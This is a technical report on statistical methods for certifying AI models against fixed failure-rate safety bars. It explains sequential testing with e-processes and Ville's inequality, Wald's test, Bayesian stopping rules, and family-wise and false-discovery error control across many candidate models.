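# Certifying AI models against a fixed safety bar with error guarantees that hold whenever testing stops

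## What it means to certify a model against a fixed bar

Certifying an AI model against a fixed bar means declaring, based on a test, that the model meets a limit the tester chose before testing began. The limit is often a maximum failure rate, such as 5% harmful responses. The declaration can be wrong because a test covers only some of the inputs the model will receive in use. The statistics of certification is mostly about keeping the chance of a wrong declaration below a stated level without testing more than necessary.

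Fixed safety bars already exist. MLCommons, an industry consortium, reserves the top grade in its AILuminate safety test for systems that give violating responses less than 0.1% of the time (*Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a given use. Its example includes an evaluation showing that the rate of some risk is at or below a threshold, within a statistical confidence interval.

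### One developer, twenty candidates

Suppose a developer has 20 candidates (systems, versions or configurations it might release) and will release only those whose rate of harmful responses is below 5%. This limit is the bar, written p0. To test a candidate, the developer draws prompts from a large pool and grades each response as harmful or harmless. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a handbook for evaluators, calls a single question a test item and a single attempt at it a trial. In this report, an item is one question or task attempt that yields one score. Each item costs money to run and grade, and testing every candidate on 200 items requires 4,000 graded responses.

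If a candidate gives 6 harmful responses to 200 items, its observed rate is 3%. The bar applies to the true rate p, which is the share of harmful responses the candidate would give over the whole population of prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes much the same distinction between accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. A developer who cares only about a fixed list of questions can run the whole list and be nearly done, but most safety claims also cover prompts that aren't on the list.

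The true rate also depends on how the model is tested. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an observed harm rate depends on the model, how harm is elicited, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Changing the grader changes p even when the model stays the same. A bar of 5% therefore means little until the developer has also fixed the pool of prompts and the grader.

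The simplest calculations assume that items are independent and identically distributed. This means that every item comes from the same population and that, once the true failure rate is known, the score on one item doesn't help predict the score on another. The number of failures in n items then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Questions about a shared passage violate this assumption, as do prompts that a red team picks because the previous one nearly worked. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that searching for hard cases this way supports no conclusion about average performance.

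### Where the burden of proof lies

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that is kept unless the data give strong evidence against it. For certification, the null hypothesis is that the candidate's failure rate p is at or above the 5% bar. The developer then computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Because the null hypothesis includes every rate from 5% up, the developer calculates the p-value at exactly 5%, the rate at which a misleadingly good result is most likely. The developer certifies the candidate if the p-value is at most the error level α, here 0.05. A candidate that misses the bar then has at most a 5% chance of being certified.

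With no failures in n items, the p-value is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 59. (With a 1% bar, the same formula gives 299 items, the figure Kaur reports.) On 200 items, the p-value is 0.026 with 4 failures and 0.062 with 5, so the developer certifies a candidate with at most 4. A candidate therefore needs an observed failure rate of 2% or lower to show that its true rate is below 5%. The candidate with 6 failures, a rate of 3%, is not certified.

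This is harsh on some good candidates. The power of a test is the probability that it certifies a candidate that meets the bar. With 200 items, power is about 95% for a true rate of 1%, 63% for 2%, and under 10% for 4%. Adding items increases power, which is why the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to weigh statistical power against budget when they choose the number of items.

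If the null hypothesis is reversed, the candidate is presumed to meet the bar until the data show otherwise. With 20 items, the developer would need 4 or more failures to reject that presumption at the 0.05 level. A candidate with a true failure rate of 10%, double the bar, has fewer than 4 failures 87% of the time, so if all twenty candidates were that bad, about seventeen would pass. Under the original null hypothesis, 20 items are too few to certify any candidate, because even zero failures gives a p-value of 0.36. Testing too little therefore gets a developer fewer certificates when the burden of proof is on the candidate, but more when it is on the critic.

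The reversed null hypothesis is appropriate for finding faults. Zhou and colleagues build their audits around two opposed hypotheses. The first is that the system has no failure mode, meaning no sufficiently common subgroup of inputs on which its performance drops below a threshold. Evidence against this hypothesis proves that the system is not robust, but a lack of such evidence does not prove that it is robust. To get a positive verdict, they test a second hypothesis, that the auditor's own strategy will eventually uncover a failure mode. Rejecting it means only that the system has passed this auditor's test. The verdict extends to the system as a whole if the auditor would, given enough time, find a failure mode in any system that has one, which is a strong assumption for most red teams.

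Some testers prefer to report an upper limit, which is the highest true rate still compatible with the data at 95% confidence. Certifying when this limit is below the bar is the same test in a different form. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, gives an example in which a check for false alarms found none among 20 components, for an upper limit of 13.9%. The check passed because the tolerance, fixed beforehand, was 20%, but the same result would have been far from meeting a 5% bar.

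### Ruling out a dangerous capability

The claim that an agent cannot carry out a cyberattack can be tested in the same way as the claim that a chatbot seldom gives harmful answers. The developer counts each completed attack as a failure, sets a bar for the completion rate, and tests the null hypothesis that the agent's rate is at or above that bar. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) takes this approach, with certificates that bound the probability that an agent completes a multi-step task within a budget of attempts. Under the simplest assumptions, 59 independent attempts without a success certify a completion rate below 5% per attempt.

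Whether a bar is strict enough depends a good deal on how many attempts the agent gets. An agent that succeeds just under 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries, so a 5% bar that is tolerable for rude answers may be useless for intrusions.

Clean attempts, however many, can show that a model rarely produces a harmful output but not that it cannot. According to Kaur, one reproduced harmful output is strong evidence that a model can produce it, while a clean record is little evidence about whether another method of elicitation would succeed. A developer can therefore certify only a low completion rate under a stated procedure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* is similarly cautious about its own certificates, which rest on modelling assumptions that its audits do not test.

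### Certified, shown to miss, undecided

A refused certificate often means only that there was too little evidence, though people tend to read it as proof that the model missed the bar. In the running case with 200 items, 4 or fewer failures certify the candidate. If there are 16 or more, they show at the same error level that the candidate misses the bar, since the probability of that many failures would be 0.044 if the true rate were exactly 5%. Anything from 5 to 15 failures is too little evidence for either conclusion.

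*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) turns these outcomes into a stopping rule. After each sampled answer, the procedure puts a margin of error around the observed violation rate. Sampling stops with a positive verdict if the whole interval lies at or below the limit, stops with a negative verdict if the whole interval lies above it, and otherwise continues.

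A candidate without a certificate isn't released, whether it is undecided or has been shown to miss the bar. The developer can pay to test an undecided candidate on more items, but more testing would waste money on a proven failure. An undecided candidate isn't necessarily close to the bar. For example, a candidate with no failures in 20 items is still undecided, and it may be excellent.

Further testing usually resolves the matter, but not always. If a candidate's true rate is exactly 5%, any procedure that limits each kind of wrong verdict to 5%, however long it runs, must leave the candidate undecided at least 90% of the time. Candidates very near the bar can require an almost unlimited number of test items, so that number needs a cap. Medicine had the same problem with Abraham Wald's sequential test, published in 1945, which continues until the data favour one of two hypotheses. *Trial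 Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that the prospect of a trial with no end may be why the test never caught on in medicine.

### What repeated looks do to an ordinary test

A developer who pays for each test item will want to stop early. A candidate model with no failures could be certified after 59 items, without running the other 141. The obvious plan is to recompute the p-value after every item and stop as soon as it falls to 0.05 or below.

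The plan breaks the guarantee because it gives the candidate several chances to pass, and the candidate needs only one. A candidate checked this way can earn a certificate at item 59 with no failures, at item 93 with at most one, and at items 124, 153 and 181 with at most two, three and four. If its true failure rate is exactly 5%, its probability of passing each check, taken alone, is just under 5%. Its probability of passing at least one check within 200 items is about 12% by exact binomial calculation, compared with 2.6% for a single test at the end.

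Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect in 1969. A look is an analysis of all the data gathered so far. For a test with a nominal error of 5%, they found that the actual error is 14.2% after 5 equally spaced looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000, according to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) has a similar table, in which the error reaches 100% with unlimited looks. This happens because chance fluctuations, measured against their standard error, eventually cross any fixed line.

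Those percentages are for two-sided tests on normally distributed data. The error grows more slowly with pass/fail scores, because failures come in whole numbers and each test usually runs at less than its nominal error. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) repeated the 1969 calculation for coin-toss data in 10,000 simulations, with a test after every observation. The error was about 17% by 50 observations and 23% by 100. AI leaderboards have the same problem. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally accurate models and examined their ranks 200 times. At a nominal 5% error, standard methods produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

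The classical fix is to require stronger evidence at each look. Pocock calculated that keeping the overall error at 5% requires a significance level of 0.0158 at each of five looks, or 0.0106 at each of ten. This method requires setting the number of looks in advance. Alpha spending, a later refinement, removes that requirement, but the decision to take a look still must not depend on the data. Developers violate this condition when they extend the test for a borderline candidate or cut it short for one that is doing well.

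An anytime-valid procedure lets the developer check the results after every item and stop for any reason, including running out of budget. An ordinary guarantee keeps the probability of certifying a model that does not meet the bar to at most α, but only at a sample size n fixed beforehand. An anytime-valid guarantee keeps the probability of certifying such a model at any point during testing to at most α. The usual tool is the e-process, a running measure of evidence that remains valid whenever testing stops. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the same kind of guarantee for a different bar, which limits the probability that further use produces a failure not yet seen in testing.

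The stopping rule matters to a developer who promises to certify no more than 5% of the candidates that miss the bar, because it changes how often such candidates are certified. Some statisticians don't accept that stopping rules should matter at all. Anscombe (1963) argued for the likelihood principle in *Sequential Medical Trials*, a long review of Armitage's book of the same name. Under this principle, the evidence depends on the data and not on the experimenter's plans for stopping. There is much to be said for this as an account of evidence, but the developer's promise is about the frequency of errors.

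### A bar is not a ranking

Much published testing compares models with each other, but the best of twenty models is not necessarily good enough. If the twenty true failure rates run from 1% to 3%, all the models should be certified, whatever their order, but if the best fails 7% of the time, none should be. Khosravi and Huo define a model's true rank as one plus the number of models with strictly higher ability, so adding a strong model moves weaker ones down the ranking without changing whether they meet the bar.

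Either certifying a model or ranking it against another can require more test items. A candidate with a true rate of 1% has a 95% chance of clearing a 5% bar on 200 items. Distinguishing it from a rival at 1.2% with 80% power would take about 34,000 items per model, if the two answer separate samples. But a candidate at 4.9% is easy to rank above one at 15% and very hard to certify against the 5% bar.

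AILuminate combines the two kinds of statement in one scale. Its grades from "Poor" to "Very Good" compare a system's violations with those of a reference built from two small open-weight models, while "Excellent" has a fixed limit of 0.1% violations. Of the 15 systems listed for version 1.0, mostly models from 2024, four were graded "Very Good" and none "Excellent". MLCommons warns that a good grade means risk no higher than the reference's, not an absence of risk. An unchanged system could lose its grade if a better reference were adopted.

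Sometimes a developer can make only a relative claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* has a template for fields with no settled ground truth, in which the developer argues that the new system is no less safe than an accepted comparator. Where a fixed limit exists, the developer can test each candidate separately against it and stop testing one without waiting for the other nineteen.

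## Testing one candidate until the evidence suffices

Certifying a candidate poses much the same problem as acceptance inspection, in which a buyer samples a batch of goods to decide whether to take it. Inspecting each item costs money, and a few items are often enough to judge a very good or very bad batch. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test of 1945 lets the inspector stop early in such cases. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) name industrial quality control and clinical trials as the traditional applications of sequential analysis.

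### Wald's test with a 5% bar

Wald's test compares how probable the results are under two specific failure rates. In the running example, these are the 5% bar and 2%, a rate the developer hopes its candidate has. A harmless response has probability 0.98 if the true rate is 2% and 0.95 if it is 5%. A harmful response has probability 0.02 or 0.05, respectively. The developer keeps a running likelihood ratio that starts at 1, multiplying it by 0.98/0.95 (about 1.032) after each harmless response and by 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 after each harmful one.

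Testing ends in acceptance when the ratio reaches an upper limit A, and in rejection when it reaches a lower limit. Let α be the probability of accepting a candidate whose rate is 5%, and β the probability of rejecting one whose rate is 2%. Every series of results that ends in acceptance is at least A times as probable at a 2% rate as at a 5% rate. Together, these series have probability 1 − β at 2%, so their probability at 5%, which is α, is at most (1 − β)/A. Wald therefore set A at (1 − β)/α, and the same reasoning for rejection puts the lower limit at β/(1 − α). If α and β are both 0.05, the limits are 19 and 1/19, and a candidate with no failures reaches 19 at item 95.

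The upper limit of 19 is safe only if the developer abandons every candidate that hits the lower limit. If testing continued, some of those candidates would later reach the upper limit and pass. Setting β to zero, which means never abandoning a candidate, raises the upper limit to 1/α, or 20. A candidate with no failures then needs 97 items, two more than before, but the developer no longer has to commit to any rule about when to abandon a candidate.

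### Evidence as money in a betting game

The running ratio is an e-process. An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains e-values through a game in which a statistician bets against the null hypothesis. Here, the developer starts with $1 and stakes all of it on the result of the next item, at odds that would be fair if the true failure rate were exactly 5%, then stakes whatever is left on each later item in turn.

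A bet on a 2% failure rate pays 0.98/0.95 per dollar for a harmless response and 0.4 for a failure. At a true rate of 5%, the average payment is 0.95 × 0.98/0.95 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.98 + 0.02 = 1, so the developer breaks even on average. At 10% the average is about 0.97, so the developer tends to lose. The developer can't expect to gain at any failure rate at or above the bar, so a large sum is evidence against all of those rates at once.

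An e-process is updated after each item and is an e-value whenever the developer stops. Multiplying the payments gives an e-process, provided the developer fixes each bet before seeing its result. Chugg and colleagues point out that a series of numbers that are each valid e-values at a fixed sample size need not be an e-process, because a developer could stop at whichever happened to be largest.

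Jean Ville proved the central result, Ville's inequality, in 1939. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why when α = 0.05, suppose the developer stops when the money first reaches $20, or at item N if that comes sooner. Choosing when to quit can't turn a fair or losing game into a winning one, so the average amount at the stop is at most $1. Let π be the probability of having reached $20. Since the money is never negative, the average amount is at least 20π. Therefore 20π is at most 1, and π is at most 0.05. The bound is the same for every N, so it holds however long testing goes on.

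The argument requires only that the expected score of the next item, given all earlier results, always equals the true mean (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020, *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*). This is a weaker condition than independence, and drawing each item at random from a large fixed pool satisfies it.

### The running example, item by item

The developer certifies the candidate when the evidence reaches 20. This happens at item 97 with no failures, 127 with one, 158 with two, 188 with three and 219 with four. Each failure delays certification by about 30 items because it multiplies the evidence by 0.4, and it takes about that many harmless responses to make up the loss.

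The ordinary 59-item test allows only one check of the results and no failures. A candidate with a true failure rate of 2% passes only 30% of the time. The sequential test requires 38 more items without a failure, but the developer can check the results after every item and continue testing after a failure.

How good this trade is depends on the candidate's true rate. Suppose the developer's budget covers at most 200 items per candidate. By exact binomial calculation, the sequential test certifies a candidate with a true rate of 1% within that budget about 90% of the time and uses 134 items on average. The fixed test, run once at item 200, certifies such a candidate 95% of the time but always uses all 200 items. At a true rate of 2%, the sequential test certifies 53% of candidates within the budget, against 63% for the fixed test, and saves only about 32 items on average. However, a developer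 who runs out of budget during the sequential test can ask for more money and continue from item 201, which the fixed test would not allow.

Without a cap on the number of items, a candidate with a true failure rate of 2% needs about 247 items on average. About one in seven such candidates has no failures in its first 97 items and passes there. More than half pass by item 188, but some need many hundreds.

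### What a certificate costs

The average of 247 comes from a simple formula. The evidence is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and each item adds or subtracts a fixed amount. In natural logarithms, a harmless response adds 0.0311 and a failure subtracts 0.916. If the true rate is 2%, the average gain per item is

0.98 × 0.0311 − 0.02 × 0.916 = 0.0121.

The developer needs a total of log 20, which is 3.00. Another of Wald's results, known as Wald's identity, equates the expected total at the stopping time with the average gain per item times the expected number of items. Testing stops almost exactly at the threshold, so the expected number of items is about 3.00/0.0121, or 247. In general,

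expected number of items ≈ log(1/α) / (expected growth of log evidence per item).

If the developer bets on the candidate's true rate q, the expected growth is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the bar p0, a standard measure of how easily data from one distribution can be told apart from data from another:

q log(q/p0) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p0)).

Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, prove a version of this result for independent items and check it by simulation. Their example tests whether a coin lands heads 50% of the time when the true rate is 65%. For a threshold of 20, the formula predicts 65.6 tosses, and the average over 200,000 simulated runs was 68.2. The simulated average is slightly higher because the evidence usually jumps a little past the threshold. The standard deviation was 53 tosses, nearly as large as the average, so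 a developer who plans for only the average number of items will often need more.

The average number of items needed grows slowly as the error level α gets stricter, because α enters the formula only through its logarithm. Cutting α from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the average in the running example from 247 items to about 379. This slow growth helps when a developer has to divide the error level among many candidates. The average grows much faster as the candidate's true rate approaches the bar. Even with the best possible bet, a candidate with a true rate of 1% needs about 121 items on average, while one at 3% needs about 613 and one at 4% about 2,660. For rates near the bar, halving the distance to it roughly quadruples the number of items needed.

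### What a badly chosen bet costs

The developer doesn't know the true rate, so the bet is partly a guess. Even with a bad guess, the probability of a false certification is at most α, because Ville's inequality holds for any bet fixed in advance. But a bad guess can make testing much longer or leave a good candidate uncertified. The table shows the effect of betting on three different rates, calculated with the formula above.

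| Rate the developer bets on | Items needed with no failures | Average items if true rate is 1% | If true rate is 2% | If true rate is 3% | True rate above which evidence tends to shrink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 121 | 364 | no finite average | 2.5% |
| 2% | 97 | 139 | 247 | 1,122 | 3.3% |
| 3% | 144 | 193 | 294 | 613 | 3.9% |

If the developer bets on 1% and the true rate is 3%, about half of such candidates never earn a certificate, although they comfortably meet the bar. Polson and colleagues explain that when the bet is wrong, the growth rate of the evidence is the divergence of the true rate from the bar minus its divergence from the rate bet on. The growth rate is therefore negative whenever the true rate is closer, by this measure, to the bar than to the bet. With a bet on 2%, the evidence stops growing at a true rate of about 3.3%, and a candidate at 4% has only about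 a 26% chance of ever passing.

Overoptimistic bets are the more dangerous kind. The extreme case is a bet on a failure rate of zero, which pays 1/0.95 for each harmless response and nothing after a failure. The money reaches 20 after 59 harmless responses, but a single failure wipes it out for good, so this bet is equivalent to the fixed 59-item test. If the true rate is 2%, it has a higher average payment per item than a bet on 2% (1.032 against 1.019), yet about 70% of the time it loses everything before reaching 20. Researchers therefore judge bets by the expected logarithm of the payment rather than the expected payment. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses this standard, known as the Kelly criterion, to choose test questions as well as bets.

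A good remedy is for the developer to split the starting dollar equally among the three rates in the table, run three games on the same items, and add up the money. The total is still an e-process, since an average of e-processes is one. It is always at least a third of what the best game would have held had it started with the whole dollar. At a true rate of 3%, the average number of items tested falls from 1,122 to at most about 840. At 2% it rises from 247 to at most about 340, and a candidate with no failures passes at item 89.

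Reporting only the most successful of three games is not valid. Polson and colleagues give the example of two people who each bet $1 on a fair coin, one on heads and one on tails, and double their money if they win. After one toss, one of them always has $2, so the larger amount has an expected value of $2 instead of $1.

The developer can also change the bet during the test. If the developer estimates a rate near 3% from the first hundred items, later bets can be on 3%, as long as each bet depends only on earlier results. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas work largely with bets of this kind. Learning the right bet uses up some items, but the developer doesn't have to guess well at the start.

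### Partial scores and confidence sequences

Graders don't always score responses as simply harmful or harmless. A grader might give 0.5 to a response that is harmful only in part, and the bar then limits the average score. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting test covers any score between 0 and 1. In the notation of Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, the evidence against an average of m after n items is the product of the factors

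1 + λ(X − m),

one for each item, where X is the item's score and λ is the bet. A negative λ makes money when scores are lower than m. If the average score really is m, each factor has an expected value of exactly 1. The developer must keep λ small enough that no factor can be negative.

The running example is the special case with m = 0.05 and λ = −0.63. A harmless response gives a factor of 1.032 and a failure gives 0.4, as before. A response scored 0.5 would give 0.72.

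The same method can also estimate the candidate's true average. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas imagine one game for every possible average m from 0 to 1, all played on the same data. At each time, they keep the set of values whose games have not yet reached 1/α. This set excludes the true average only if that average's own game has reached 1/α, and the probability that this ever happens is at most α. These sets form a confidence sequence, which contains the true average at all sample sizes at once with probability at least 1 − α. A developer who wants only an upper limit certifies the candidate when that limit falls below the bar.

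Suppose the developer bets on a failure rate of 2% in every game against a higher rate, and the candidate has no failures. The upper limit falls below 10% after 36 items, below 5% after 97 and below 3% after 293, but it can never fall below 2%. Howard and colleagues note that the simplest confidence sequences, obtained from Wald's test, do not shrink to zero width, because they rest on a single alternative. Spreading the money over many bets, or changing the bet over time, solves this.

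An older approach skips the games and uses a formula for the margin of error. It rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of scores between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its true value. In the version by Howard and colleagues, the one-sided margin after t items, scaled to scores between 0 and 1, is

0.85 × √[(log log(2t) + 0.72 log(5.2/α)) / t].

This is easy to compute and valid at every sample size, but it is very wide for rare failures. A candidate with an observed failure rate of 2% would need about 4,460 items before the upper limit fell below 5%, compared with about 250 for the bet on 2%. Even a candidate with no failures would need about 1,570. The formula always allows for the largest possible variance, 0.25, although the variance at a failure rate of 2% is 0.0196, about thirteen times smaller. Howard and colleagues recommend the closed-form version only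 where simplicity is vital, and they offer tighter alternatives that take the variance into account.

Asiaee measured the difference while testing whether simplified versions of a neural network behave like the original when an experimenter alters their internal states. One version agreed with the original about 98.4% of the time. To certify at least 95% agreement (a 5% bar on disagreement), the betting method needed 342 samples and a Hoeffding-type sequence needed 9,849. Part of the gap comes from his choice of Hoeffding sequence, which is cruder than the one by Howard and colleagues. The two-sided form of theirs would need about 3,800 samples.

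The betting test could also need fewer samples. Asiaee's bet starts at zero, adapts as results come in and never exceeds one half. A bet based on the true rate from the start would take about 183 samples on average.

### Giving up on a bad candidate

A candidate with a true rate of 10% will almost certainly never reach 20, so the developer needs a way to stop testing it. The developer can simply quit, since abandoning a candidate never causes a false certification, but quitting too soon risks losing a good one.

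Wald's lower limit controls that risk. If the developer abandons a candidate when its evidence falls to 1/20, a candidate with a true rate of 2% or less has at most a 5% chance of being abandoned. Ville's inequality gives this bound too, because the reciprocal of the evidence is an e-process when the true rate is 2% or less. For a candidate with a true rate of 10%, the evidence falls to 1/20 after a little over 50 items on average.

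Evidence of 1/20 means the results are twenty times as probable at 5% as at 2%. That counts against 2% but leaves 4% open, so it doesn't prove that the candidate misses the bar. Chugg and colleagues note more generally that a small e-value need not support the null hypothesis, because poor bets can produce one even when the null is false.

To show that a candidate misses the bar, the developer needs a mirror e-process, which tests the null hypothesis that the failure rate is at most 5% by betting on a higher rate. If the bet is on 10%, each failure multiplies the evidence by 2 and each harmless response multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. The evidence reaches 20 after five failures in a row, 12 failures in 100 items, or 19 in 200. A candidate with a true failure rate of 10% reaches 20 after roughly 155 items on average, and one with a rate of 20% after roughly 35.

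The developer can run both e-processes on the same items and stop when either reaches 20, so that each kind of wrong verdict has a probability of at most 5%. The mirror e-process bets on a rate of 10% and tends to shrink when the true rate is below about 7.2%, so it may miss a candidate that narrowly fails the bar. For a candidate at 10%, proving failure also takes about three times as many items as reaching Wald's lower limit. A developer who only wants to know what to release can do without the mirror, but one who has to justify a rejection, or decide whether a model needs retraining, may find it worth the extra items.

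### Bayesian stopping rules

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with each result to get a posterior. Like the evidence in Anscombe's argument, the posterior does not depend on the stopping plan, but whether the evaluator can check it as often as they like without weakening the guarantee depends on which guarantee the developer wants.

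*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a Bayesian stopping tool from the UK AI Security Institute. The tool stops testing when the credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated posterior probability, is narrower than a chosen width. It also has a fallback for when the interval has nearly stopped shrinking. In nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, the rule would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%, and the scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method assumes that results within a group are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that the evaluator presents items in random order.

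These savings are large, but they apply to estimating the success rate. The default target in the trials was a 97% interval less than 5 percentage points wide. An interval from 2.5% to 7% meets that target but leaves open whether the candidate clears a 5% bar. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, Pilditch's tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so testing continues longer. This makes the tool less likely to miss a rare dangerous success, but a rule about width does not by itself limit the probability of a false certification.

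A Bayesian rule for certification would stop when the posterior probability that the failure rate is below 5% reaches 95%. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, this happens after 58 clean items, at item 92 with one failure, or at item 123 with two. Each stopping point is one item earlier than with the repeatedly checked p-value, so a candidate with a true failure rate of exactly 5% has about the same 12% chance of passing within 200 items.

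The rule does provide a different guarantee. If the failure rates of the developer's candidates follow the prior, at least 95% of the certified candidates will meet the bar, whatever the stopping rule. Many developers would prefer this to a limit on α because it describes the candidates they release. But the guarantee depends on the prior, and a uniform prior is a poor description of models already trained to be safe. A uniform prior gives a candidate only a 5% chance of meeting the bar, but it is less strict than that suggests, because most of the remaining 95% is on failure rates so high that a few test items rule them out. If the real candidates' failure rates cluster just above 5%, far more than 5% of the certificates could be false.

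Bayes factors can mislead in a similar way. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, averaging each hypothesis's predictions over a prior. Polson and colleagues show that it is an e-value if the null hypothesis is taken to be that average. This does not guarantee that it is an e-value for every failure rate the null hypothesis includes. With uniform priors over the failure rates below and above 5%, the Bayes factor passes 20 after only 14 clean items, which a candidate with a true failure rate of exactly 5% has a 49% chance of producing.

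The developer can fix this by comparing the rates below the bar with the bar itself, instead of with an average over the rates above it. The developer still averages the probability of the results over a uniform prior on rates from 0 to 5%, but now divides by their probability at exactly 5%. This is the same as splitting the starting dollar evenly over all bets below the bar, so Ville's inequality applies. The evidence now reaches 20 after 88 clean items. A developer who knows from earlier versions that rates near 2% are typical can bet more of the dollar on those rates without weakening the guarantee.

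## Controlling errors over many candidates

A test with a 5% error level limits the chance of certifying any one bad candidate to 5%, but the developer in the running example has twenty candidates to test. Suppose all twenty have a true failure rate of exactly 5%, so none is below the bar, and each must complete its own 59-item test with no failures to pass. Each candidate passes with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. If the tests are independent, the probability that no candidate passes is 0.9515²⁰, or 37%, so the developer issues at least one false certificate 63% of the time. Even if ten candidates were excellent and only ten had a failure rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false certificate would be 39%.

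### Two ways to count false certificates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false certification among the candidates. The false discovery rate, which Benjamini and Hochberg introduced in 1995, is the expected share of certified candidates that miss the bar, where the share counts as zero if no candidate is certified. The two rates are equal if every candidate misses the bar, because any certification is then false. If some candidates meet the bar, the false discovery rate can be lower than the family-wise error rate.

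A procedure that always certifies nine good candidates and, half the time, also certifies a bad one has a family-wise error rate of 50%. Its false discovery rate is only 5%, because the false share of the list is one in ten half the time and zero otherwise. The false discovery rate is exactly the chance that a model drawn at random from the list is bad, but developers don't choose products at random. A model that seldom refuses may well be both the most capable and the most harmful. If the bad candidate is such a model, a developer who releases the most capable model on the list will release a bad one half the time.

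The family-wise error rate is therefore the right one to control when releasing a single model. The false discovery rate suits a shortlist for further study, such as candidates for red-teaming. Including a model that fails the safety bar wastes some of the red team's time, but the developer may accept one such model in twenty in return for a longer list.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The simplest way to control the family-wise error rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error level by the number of candidates. Each of the twenty gets a level of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false certificate is at most 20 × 0.0025 = 5%. This bound holds whether or not the tests are independent.

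By Ville's inequality, at a level of 0.0025 a candidate's evidence must reach 400 instead of 20. Since 400 is 20 squared, this takes about twice as many items. A candidate with no failures needs 193 items instead of 97, and one with a true failure rate of 2% needs about 493 on average instead of 247. The number grows slowly as candidates are added, and with 1,000 of them that average would be about 816 items each.

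Holm's 1979 procedure relaxes the requirement as candidates pass. The developer ranks the candidates by evidence. The strongest still needs 400, but if it passes, the next needs only 19/0.05 = 380, the one after that 360, and so on down to 20 for the last. The procedure stops at the first candidate that falls short.

Holm's procedure keeps the probability of certifying any bad candidate to at most 5%. Suppose m candidates miss the bar, and consider the first of them to pass. Every candidate that passed earlier was good, so at least m had not yet passed and the requirement was at least m/0.05. The probability that any of the m bad candidates ever reaches m/0.05 is at most m × 0.05/m, or 5%. Holm's procedure certifies everything that Bonferroni does and sometimes more, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity. In practice the gain from Holm's procedure is often small, because the strongest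 candidate must still reach 400 before any other can benefit.

### Closed testing with e-values

Holm's procedure is a special case of closed testing. For every possible group of candidates, including groups of one, the developer tests the null hypothesis that all members miss the bar. The developer certifies a candidate only if this hypothesis is rejected for every group that contains it. One group consists of exactly the candidates that miss the bar. Certifying any of them requires rejecting a true hypothesis about that group, which happens at most 5% of the time.

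Twenty candidates form more than a million groups, so the method needs a shortcut. Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, give one for a procedure called e-Holm, in which the evidence for a group is the average of its members' evidence. The developer rejects a group's hypothesis if the average is at least 20. The hardest group for a strong candidate contains that candidate and everyone whose evidence is below 20, because adding anyone stronger would only help the average. The candidate therefore passes if its evidence is at least

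20 + the sum of (20 − e) over all candidates whose evidence e is below 20.

A candidate's evidence must exceed 20 by at least the combined shortfall of all the candidates below 20. If the other nineteen have no evidence, it needs 20 + 19 × 20 = 400, the same as under Bonferroni. If all twenty reach 20 together, they all pass with 97 clean items each, whereas Bonferroni and Holm would certify none of them. A developer can drop candidates it expects to be weak before testing begins, since each may add up to 20 to what the others need. Dropping them after seeing their results would break the guarantee.

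Hartog and Lei also show that the probability of e-Holm ever certifying a bad candidate is at most α, even if the developer applies the rule after every item. A candidate therefore keeps its certificate even if its evidence later falls.

### The e-BH procedure

For shortlists, Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure to e-values and called the result e-BH. With twenty candidates and a false discovery rate of 5%, it works as follows:

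1. Rank the candidates from most evidence to least.
2. Compare the evidence of the candidate at rank k with 400/k, which is 400 for the first, 200 for the second, 40 for the tenth and 20 for the last.
3. Find the lowest-placed candidate that meets its requirement, and certify it along with everyone ranked above it.

A candidate can therefore pass without meeting the requirement at its own rank. In the table below, seven candidates have some evidence and the other thirteen each have evidence of 10.

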